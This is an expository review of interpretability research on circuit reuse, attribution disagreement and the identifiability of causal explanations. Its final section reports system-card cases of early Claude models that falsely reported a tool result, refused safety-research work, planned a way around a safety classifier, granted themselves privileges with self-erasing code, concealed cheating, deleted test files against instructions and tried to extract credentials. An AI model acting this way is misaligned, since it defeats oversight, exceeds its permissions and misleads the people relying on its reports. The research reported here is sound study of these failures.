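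A component is also a place in the network, not a state, so the same attention head can carry "Mary" on one prompt and "Kelly" on the next. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. It seems to fetch whatever the task requires, so we can know that it contributed to an answer without knowing what it contributed. A general claim has to link a type of state to a type of output, and we can't identify the type of state just from seeing the same component recur.

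The choice of attribution method also affects which parts a researcher finds. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Changing the method altered the component circuits more than changing the task did, since the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. On a single prompt, the rank correlation between the two methods' component scores averaged 0.36.

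Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because EAP-IG estimates the effect of noising and RelP estimates the effect of denoising. But only exact interventions on a prompt could show which list is right for the model's answer to it.

The contrast between components and neurons is better supported than any individual circuit. It held for both attribution methods, and when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

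### Features that differ from prompt to prompt

Sparse autoencoder features might be a better size if neurons are too small and components are too large. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using public dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for components on every task. On three tasks, dictionaries four times as large gave similar or slightly lower reuse. The features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons.

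For the sentences with two names, 256 features appeared in at least half of the circuits. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated the features in each prompt's own circuit, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

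The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a single prompt's circuit had roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, and removing that many could do damage whichever features they were. A better control would remove the same number of features, taken from another prompt's circuit.

The conclusion is plausible anyway, since a feature that represents "Mary" would not be expected to be active when the right name is "Kelly". Similarly, a version of the Dallas prompt about Oakland would involve California features rather than Texas features, so the cause would not recur by Li and Subramani's measure. Yet replacing the Texas features with the California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which suggests that the later steps process both in the same way. The general claim would then be that the model names the capital of whichever state the features represent, and counting how often one feature recurs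 can't detect this regularity.

### What happens when the wording changes

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, kept the task the same and varied the sentence template. In one task, subject-verb agreement, the model has to continue a phrase with a singular or plural verb. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 phrases. The circuits were large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour fairly closely on average.

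The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia 160M and in two other tasks, including the one with Mary and John. This agrees with the clusters that Franco and colleagues found with ACC++.

All these phrases follow the same grammatical rule, but the verb has to agree with the first noun in "The dog next to the cats" and with the second in "The dogs said the cat". A model might therefore handle these cases through different connections, although overlap between circuits can't establish that this is the reason for the two groups.

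Random variation is a less likely explanation. Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method, CEAP, that gives circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG when the researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step, then sums the products.

Suppose that an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0.5, and doesn't change in the second, where the gradient is 1.5:

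EAP-IG: 4 × (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 4

CEAP: 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 2

EAP-IG credits an activation for a gradient that applied only after the activation had stopped changing. The two groups of templates appeared even with the more carefully computed score, and circuits within each group were similar, so noise in the scores can't easily explain the groups.

Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which the difference affected behaviour. Patching a circuit they had found on one phrase made the model favour plural verbs, but patching the same circuit on another phrase made it favour singular verbs. An intervention based on one correctly traced output can therefore have the opposite effect on another.

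They interpret this to mean that models learn redundant algorithms for what people regard as one task. They tested whether sparse training might force a model to merge these algorithms, using the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. This suggests that the sparse models may simply have used more of their parts for several purposes.

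Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, so each task has one circuit by definition. But a general mapping would be useful only if researchers could tell which prompts belong to a task without first tracing each one, and Wu and colleagues say there is not yet a principled way to do so.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Besides measuring how many parts two circuits share, researchers can test whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each variant, they found one circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task.

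They measured faithfulness, which is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces by itself:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and an alternative. In the empty circuit, every part takes its activation from a prompt with that alternative answer. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

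In one of the tasks, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then answers a question about what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The two sets of questions differed only in the object's position in the list.

Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. Such one-way results are hard to interpret because the larger circuit may contain the smaller one's mechanism,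 or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms within one task.

Overlap predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither.

A faithful circuit found from many prompts doesn't establish that each output had the same cause either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and looked for one circuit for both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of two mechanisms, and this couldn't be seen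 from its scores.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. In the seven clearest cases, this grouping separated the two variants. In the other cases, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

A poor faithfulness score on a single prompt may also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually come from dividing by a very small number. If a change in the prompt shifts the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's output by 0.11, faithfulness is 11. If the shifts are 0.9 and 0.8, faithfulness is about 0.89. The circuit's shift is off by 0.1 in both cases, but the first score looks like a complete failure.

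### Different circuits that do the same work

Circuits can also look different when nothing important has changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to write D. They drew tokens from a different frequency band in each of four conditions, from rare to common, and in a fifth they sampled tokens as often as they occur in ordinary text. They found three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

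Circuits from different frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare text tokens were larger. These differences don't necessarily mean that the models use special mechanisms for rare text tokens, because Makou and colleagues found that connections from only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. A core of connections shared by circuits from most bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. The researchers could also replace activations from one band with activations from another.

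Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the prompts may determine which one ACDC keeps. Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialization.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide this problem. They often keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, rather than only the connections that the search selected, so the test can't show whether the selected connections are enough on their own. Keeping the extra connections raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

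Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to either copy an item from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the tests found different circuits with different functions. This makes the negative result for text token frequency more convincing. However, the tests could miss accuracy differences below about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and they didn't cover features inside components.

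In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, Makou and colleagues got the same result. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' findings, but Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure. A model could use the same mechanism for rare and common nouns but another when the verb has to agree with a different noun. Wu and colleagues also relied mainly on overlap between circuits, so some of the separation they found might disappear if they tested each group's circuits on the other group's sentences.

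### What would make two circuits the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when circuits in two different models count as the same. Suppose that a researcher finds two heads in layer 4 that track noun phrases, an example that Trott uses in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. If someone retrained the model from a different random seed, there would be no reason to expect the same numbered heads to do this job, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five respects in which the two circuits might still correspond:

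- **Function:** ablating each circuit changes behaviour in a similar way.
- **Position:** the circuits are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** their parts interact with each other and with the rest of the model in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space.

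Function is the minimum requirement. The other respects can come apart, as Trott found with heads that attend to the previous text token. In nine versions of each of four Pythia models, these heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion text tokens, but their positions varied considerably more. (Trott measured where the heads attended rather than what they caused, so this alone doesn't establish their function.)

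Some of these criteria are less useful for comparing two prompts in one model, because a head's layer and training history are the same for every prompt. Function, relations and the configuration of activations can still differ, so whether a cause recurs can depend on which criterion the researcher uses. For example, the name mover head that relied on different signals for each order of the names is the same cause by function, but a different one by its relations to earlier parts.

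### Why a cause may fail to recur

When two prompts give different circuits, there are at least three possible explanations.

The model may really use different mechanisms for the same type of output, which would be multiple realization inside a single network. To show this, researchers need circuits that fail on each other's prompts, as in the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found. The difference should also persist when researchers repeat the search. On present evidence, this happens within some ordinary tasks but is not typical, since in 43 of the 136 pairs each circuit worked on the other's prompts, and most of the remaining pairs are ambiguous.

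The difference may instead be an artefact of the method. The circuits for rare and common text tokens showed two signs of this. Repeated searches on similar prompts disagreed, and each circuit worked on the other's prompts. EAP-IG and RelP agree only weakly, which is a reason to suspect the same problem elsewhere, including in the low reuse of neurons. Li and Subramani compared which neurons appeared in the circuits for different prompts, but this doesn't show how many of those neurons were interchangeable.

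The parts being counted may also be the wrong size. Components are so large that they recur on nearly every task, and many features are so specific that they change with the name or place in the prompt. Counting either may therefore miss a regularity that exists at another level. A researcher could test for one by swapping corresponding internal states between two prompts, as in the experiment with Texas and California. If the output changes to match the new internal state, the model probably processes both in the same way, even though no single feature recurs.

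### What a difference claim loses when its cause does not recur

A claim that a feature made a difference to one output can be true whether or not the feature matters on other prompts, because the conditions in Halpern's definition of an actual cause don't involve any other prompt. In the sentences with two names, for example, if ablating the features specific to one sentence removes the right answer there, those features made a difference to that answer, even if they play no part in the next sentence.

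Trott separates idiographic claims, which describe a particular case, from nomothetic claims, which generalise. Trott's particular case is one model, and a list of the parts involved may be enough if the aim is only to describe that model. The same reasoning applies to a single forward pass.

If the same state turns up on many similar prompts, the search is less likely to have picked it by accident. When it doesn't, the claim loses that support, and the researcher has to get all the evidence from the one prompt, for instance by patching the state exactly in both directions and comparing the result with patches to random states of the same size. The researcher also can't assume that the same intervention would work on the next prompt, as the reversed effect on verbs shows.

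The claim about what a state represents is more vulnerable, because the evidence for it comes from other texts. But the state doesn't have to recur within the task. A feature for "Kelly" may be active in only a few of 1,000 sentences about pairs of people and also in thousands of other texts that mention someone called Kelly, which are enough to label it.

The lack of recurrence is a bigger problem for researchers who start from a general map and use it to explain a single case. If they used the 256 shared features to explain why a model wrote "Mary", they would be citing features whose removal left every answer correct.

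## Tests of whether a causal explanation is unique

Researchers who study one output may find several explanations that fit it equally well. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard of evidence. Two explanations of one behaviour can be incompatible because they propose different algorithms or because they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

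### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could test a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One search first ran every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. It then looked for ways to label the neurons in these circuits with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with their activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such sets of labels.

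In the other search, the researchers started with an algorithm for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the network's output must match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. In total, there were 159 ways to place the steps of these algorithms in the network.

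The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Networks with two neurons in each hidden layer had a median of 38 labelled circuits, while those with five had 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers.

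All these explanations had to fit every input. An explanation of a single output has less to fit, so at least as many candidates will qualify.

However, the totals overstate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas, and four passed the interchange test. All four amount to "at least one input is 1, but not both". Two of them differ only in which value counts as true, and the other two add a redundant step. The function was therefore fairly clear, but it was less clear which neurons computed its parts. "Both inputs are 1" always mapped to the same neuron, while "at least one input is 1" could map to either of two others.

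The search that began with circuits left more doubt about function in the same network. One neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs become 1. If a researcher counts activations above 0.321 as true, the neuron signals "neither input is 1". If the threshold is −0.003, it signals "not both inputs are 1". When exactly one input is 1, the same activation counts as false under the first label and true under the second. None of the matches that passed the interchange test used "not both" for this neuron, which suggests that interventions can rule out some labels that a search for consistent labels allows.

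### Alternatives within one group of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested for alternative causal explanations in pretrained language models. The study began with a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose researchers asked a 32-billion-parameter model a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model correctly answered "Scar", but when they removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". This shows that the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether different neurons could have had the same effect.

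Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of The Lion King's main character. The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last position with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

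Replacing all 12 usually made the model prefer the answer to the first step, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. In some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions with separate subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
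| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

Separate subsets were common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 in the logits, and in 4 of the 13 cases where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at some of the data.

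This pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose that replacing any one of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, and 12 neurons contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so separate subsets don't necessarily indicate separate mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, although replacing a subset usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

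Yavuz's results apply only to the 12 selected neurons, so a question with no separate subsets among them may still have alternative explanations elsewhere in the model.

A second experiment shows that a group of neurons can affect the answer without carrying information specific to the question. Yavuz gave a smaller Qwen model questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected the 12 neurons with the largest effects when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 on ten new questions reduced the lead by 24%. But when Yavuz instead replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed.

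The two results are compatible because these neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the answer relied on, while resampling replaced that signal with an almost identical one. The claim that the neurons made a difference to the answer is true relative to zero. But there is no support for the claim that they represented Paris, even though the group passed the usual comparison with random neurons.

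The neurons for the two-step questions were more specific, but not entirely so. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from an unrelated two-step question, the right answer typically lost 85% to 92% of its lead. Activations from the matching first step removed 152% to 189% of the lead, which reversed it. Part of the change from "Scar" to "Simba" may therefore come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

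### Equally defensible choices of method

Yavuz kept the selected neurons fixed and varied the subset, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method for finding a circuit. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work. If a provider used a circuit to do this, another competent analyst with the same model and tools should be able to reach a compatible account.

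Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, varying seven choices:

- how to score connections
- what kind of ablation to use
- where replacement activations come from
- how to measure a circuit's success
- how strict the size cut-off is
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and where most of its parts were.

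Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers. The measure of success affected the statements most, but combinations that used the same measure still gave different statements 59.4% of the time.

Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, they differed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of matched sizes differed 38.2% of the time, so the methods' circuits agreed more often than random ones did, but not often enough for two analysts to be sure of agreeing.

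For a typical pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Mahale rejects the explanation that these circuits perform the same function through different connections, like the interchangeable circuits for rare and common words, because they didn't succeed on the same examples.

Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, which means they agreed barely more often than chance predicts. Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It is needed because chance agreement can be high. For example, two circuits that are each right on 80% of examples would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

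This shows that the circuits don't reproduce one another's behaviour on each example. It is weaker evidence that the model has many different mechanisms. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small were right only about half the time, so they hardly performed the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and their kappa was still below 0.05. But at that accuracy, kappa mainly measures whether two circuits make the same rare mistakes, and two circuits could both be good accounts of the task even if their mistakes differ. Mahale studied one model and one task, and the result may not hold for larger models.

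### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The interchange test depends on a map from the network's states to the steps of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such maps to say what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Their idea, causal abstraction, is that changing the network and translating the result should give the same answer as changing the algorithm in the corresponding way:

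τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In practice, researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms a layer's activations so that each step of the algorithm has its own part of the result. They swap one step's part between two runs, reverse the map and let the network continue.

If the map from a network's internal states to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm will fit the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves this for any network and algorithm that meet five assumptions. The most important are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer has, for every possible output, a state that produces it, and that the network performs the task correctly.

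This is because the map can act like a very large lookup table. Since the activations identify the whole input, the map can extract any variable that the algorithm uses, even if the network never uses it. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whichever activations produce the output that the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the final activations into an answer.

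Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps by training them. They used an algorithm for the task with Mary and John that first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a complex map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models almost perfectly even when the models had random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that couldn't do the task. A perfect score on the interchange test is therefore no evidence about the network unless one knows how much of that score the map could produce by itself.

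### Restrictions on the map

Philosophers faced the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, the system seems to carry out far too many computations. Geiger and colleagues point out that if what a state represents depends on its role in an algorithm, a loose rule about mappings will also allow too many claims about what the network represents.

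Constructive abstraction, one of several proposed restrictions, requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own group of parts in the network, with no overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this is needed because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where each variable is. But the restriction may be too strict if the parts are single neurons, since many features are spread across neurons.

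In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the causal explanation depends on which variables one allows. A system receives four digits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. One can describe it with three variables: the first check, the second check and the output. One can also replace the second check with a variable that already contains the final answer, which the system then copies to the output. One can translate each description exactly into the other.

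But the two descriptions differ about the effect of the left check. In the first, changing it while holding the right check fixed reverses the output, whereas in the second, changing it while holding the other variable fixed leaves the output unchanged. So whether the left check made a difference depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, which depends on the choice of variables.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of activation space. In the experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, linear maps fitted the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task. This result supports the restriction, but networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. If researchers allow more complex maps, they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

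Linear maps can also give false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained maps to make a noun's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". The model they used had not learned this false rule. The map still worked, because one direction in the activations separated masculine from feminine nouns and an unrelated direction could change the verb. The map joined the two, so swapping the gender also pushed the model towards the other verb. They call this combination a parasite feature, and the subspace patching illusion is a special case of it.

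A parasite feature can also look like a plausible discovery. Llama 3.1 8B might add 27 and 64 by storing whether 7 + 4 exceeds 9 and, if so, carrying 1 to the tens. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map that seemed to find this "carry" variable, since changing it from yes to no could change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the map used only lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need them, although other parts might have compensated.

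The positions of normal activations also helped distinguish the parasite features from a genuine one. With a genuine feature for singular and plural nouns, activations from singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and activations from plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. With the parasite features, activations from both kinds of prompt lay in a region where the output didn't change, and only the intervention moved them out of it.

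Another safeguard is to test a map on cases unlike those used to train it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their complex maps failed when the test sentences contained new names. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging explanations by how well they generalise and predict. A map therefore needs support from other prompts, even when it is used to explain one output from a single forward pass.

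### Several true explanations or undecided rivals

When researchers find several explanations of an output, the explanations may all be true, or they may be rivals that the evidence hasn't separated.

Different explanations of the same output can all be true if the output has several causes. In overdetermination, two heads may each be enough to produce "yes". Yavuz's separate subsets are a different case. In the questions that had them, changing either subset was enough to make the model stop preferring the right answer, so the original answer depended on both.

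When an output has more than one cause, the difference claim can still be true of each, but none of them can be called "the" cause. The content claim can also still hold, since two states can each represent something. The general claim becomes less useful. States of one type may still reliably produce outputs of one type, but if other states produce the same outputs, nobody can tell from the output alone which state was responsible.

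Rival explanations can't all be true, even when tests don't decide between them. For example, the exact content of a neuron's activation can't be both "neither input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1". This uncertainty weakens the content claim most, but it also weakens the general claim, because rival algorithms may give different outputs for untested inputs.

A claim that a recorded intervention changed the output is much safer than a claim about which algorithm the model uses. If replacing certain activations changed the output from "91" to "81", that remains true whichever algorithm the model uses. The claim becomes doubtful when someone restates it as "the carry variable made a difference", because that variable may exist only in the researcher's map.

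Explanations that Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible because they assign the same role to different neurons may both be true as claims about what makes a difference. In their second XOR network, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1". A perfect interchange score means that changing either neuron alone had the predicted effect, so both could make a difference. The explanations conflict only if each says that its neuron is the only one with this role.

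Several checks can help to tell the two situations apart:

- **Change the candidates separately and together on the original prompt.** If each has an effect, perhaps only while the other stays at its original value, they may all be causes.
- **Look for an intervention on which the explanations disagree.** In the XOR network, a researcher could take the disputed neuron's value from the input (0, 1) and insert it into a run on (0, 0). If the neuron signals "neither", the output should change to 1. If it signals "not both", the output should stay at 0, because that label is true of both inputs.
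- **Insert values from comparable prompts.** If they work as well as the original values, as in the questions about capitals, the state probably doesn't carry what is specific to this prompt.
- **Remove the state from a normal run.** If nothing changes and no backup takes over, the model probably wasn't using it, even if changing it can control the output.
- **Repeat the search with other defensible settings.** Parts that appear each time are better candidates, but they still need an exact test on the prompt in question.

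Some explanations that seem to compete may be the same explanation in different words, like the XOR formulas that differed only in which value counted as true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent, but researchers would still have to agree on which differences matter.

Other rival explanations might fit the results of every experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that having several such explanations may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control what a network does. An engineer who wants a coding assistant to stop reporting that failed tests passed could use any explanation that identifies an effective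 change. But someone who wants to know whether the assistant was being deceptive would still have to choose between explanations that disagree about what the same internal state represents.

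## Case reports on particular outputs of large models

In early 2026, Anthropic investigated a false report much like the coding assistant's. It had given Claude Opus 4.6 a maths problem and a software tool that returned 492, although the correct answer was 491. The model wrote that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the search for the cause. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety test results, and recent ones include investigations of single outputs.

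### A false report about a tool

Anthropic's first analysis found active features for bugs and deception, so the investigators asked whether the model intended to deceive. They made an attribution graph for the answer and found two competing routes. One led from an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result. The other, which had more influence, led from an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had attended to an answer it had already computed, and that this was not intentional deception.

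The deception features in the published example became active after the model had written "491", so they can't have caused the number, though they could have affected the text that followed. The timing is enough to show this without any intervention, but it doesn't rule out an earlier state that represented deception but had no feature in the dictionary.

The positive claim, that the earlier computation produced "491", is less secure. It rests on the graph alone, because Anthropic reports no intervention on this transcript. The investigators could have suppressed the "ends in 91" feature at the question and checked whether the model then reported 492.

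### Features that investigators observed but did not change

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48, with remarks such as "I think a demon has possessed me". Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". Using an attribution graph, investigators traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, and concluded that the model had memorised a wrong answer. Independent evidence supported this conclusion, as the training process had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the answer to this problem.

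In another case, a user wrote in English about sitting up at night with a bottle of vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and an early version of the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia was already active at the word "next", before the message mentions vodka, so the vodka can't have activated it at that point. Anthropic examined five transcripts, each with a different language, and found early signs of the eventual language in all of them. But it doesn't report removing the Russia feature to see whether the model would have replied in English.

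A third user asked for help disguising test prompts so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. This is a normal part of safety research, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused. Anthropic concluded that the model refused because it perceived the task as harmful. The evidence for this causal claim is that features labelled as representing harmful requests and deception were active on the request itself, before the model began its reply.

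Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected partners, describes many more cases of this kind. They come from early versions of the model.

| What the model did | Labels of some active features |
|---|---|
| Searched the file system for the criteria for grading its task | strategic manipulation |
| Ran shell commands through an application finder when its browser tools weren't enough | stealthy investigation, security bypass |
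| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Planned a way around a safety classifier that had blocked a permissions setting | evasion, secrecy, policy violation |
| Gave itself privileges it wasn't supposed to have, using code that then erased itself | backdoors, strategic manipulation, concealment |
| Saw a forbidden answer by accident, used it, and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious | cheating, avoiding suspicion |
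| Deleted a test file after an instruction not to modify test files | self-aware rule breaking |

Anthropic does not report intervening on the features in any of these episodes, so none of them establishes a difference claim. The guilt feature may have had no effect on the decision to empty the files, or it may have made the model hesitate.

The labels can also be read in more than one way. In the blocked-setting case, secrecy features were active, but a tool that turns activations into text described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by saying that the features tracked the model getting around a check but did not show that it considered this wrong.

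The absence of an active feature is even harder to interpret. In the refusal case, the investigators worried that the model's stated reason was a cover story, and they were somewhat reassured to find no new features for concealment. When the model deleted the test file, they also found no feature for awareness of a grader, although the text-producing tool's output often mentioned a grader. They suspected that their dictionary was too small to include such a feature. The same could be true of features for concealment in the refusal case.

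### One episode with an intervention

A user asked Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model had no signing credentials and reported this. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

A feature for unsafe or risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested reading the program's memory. To test the feature's role, Anthropic used steering, which here meant adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the activations at every position in the text, at various strengths. The investigators then sampled new continuations of the transcript and had a language model judge how often the search for credentials continued.

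Subtracting the direction reduced the searching. The model didn't consider inspecting the program and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, but the model refused more often and described the task as unsafe. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the idea of the risky action and a negative attitude towards it, so that a weak activation would make the model consider the action and a strong one would make it refuse.

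This result establishes a narrow difference claim, that adding or subtracting a certain amount of this direction everywhere changes how often the search continues from this point. It doesn't establish that the risky-code feature caused the search, because it doesn't show what the feature did at its actual strength in the original run. To show that, the investigators would have had to remove the feature only where it was active and replay the original random draws. The result also gives some support to the content claim, since one would expect strengthening a signal for unsafe code to produce a refusal on safety grounds.

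The experiment also shows that we can infer little from a feature's activity alone. The risky-code feature could have been promoting the search or inhibiting it, and the steering results give some support to both interpretations.

Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active, and Anthropic's investigators speculated that the model went ahead because its drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of risk. They don't report steering those features in this episode.

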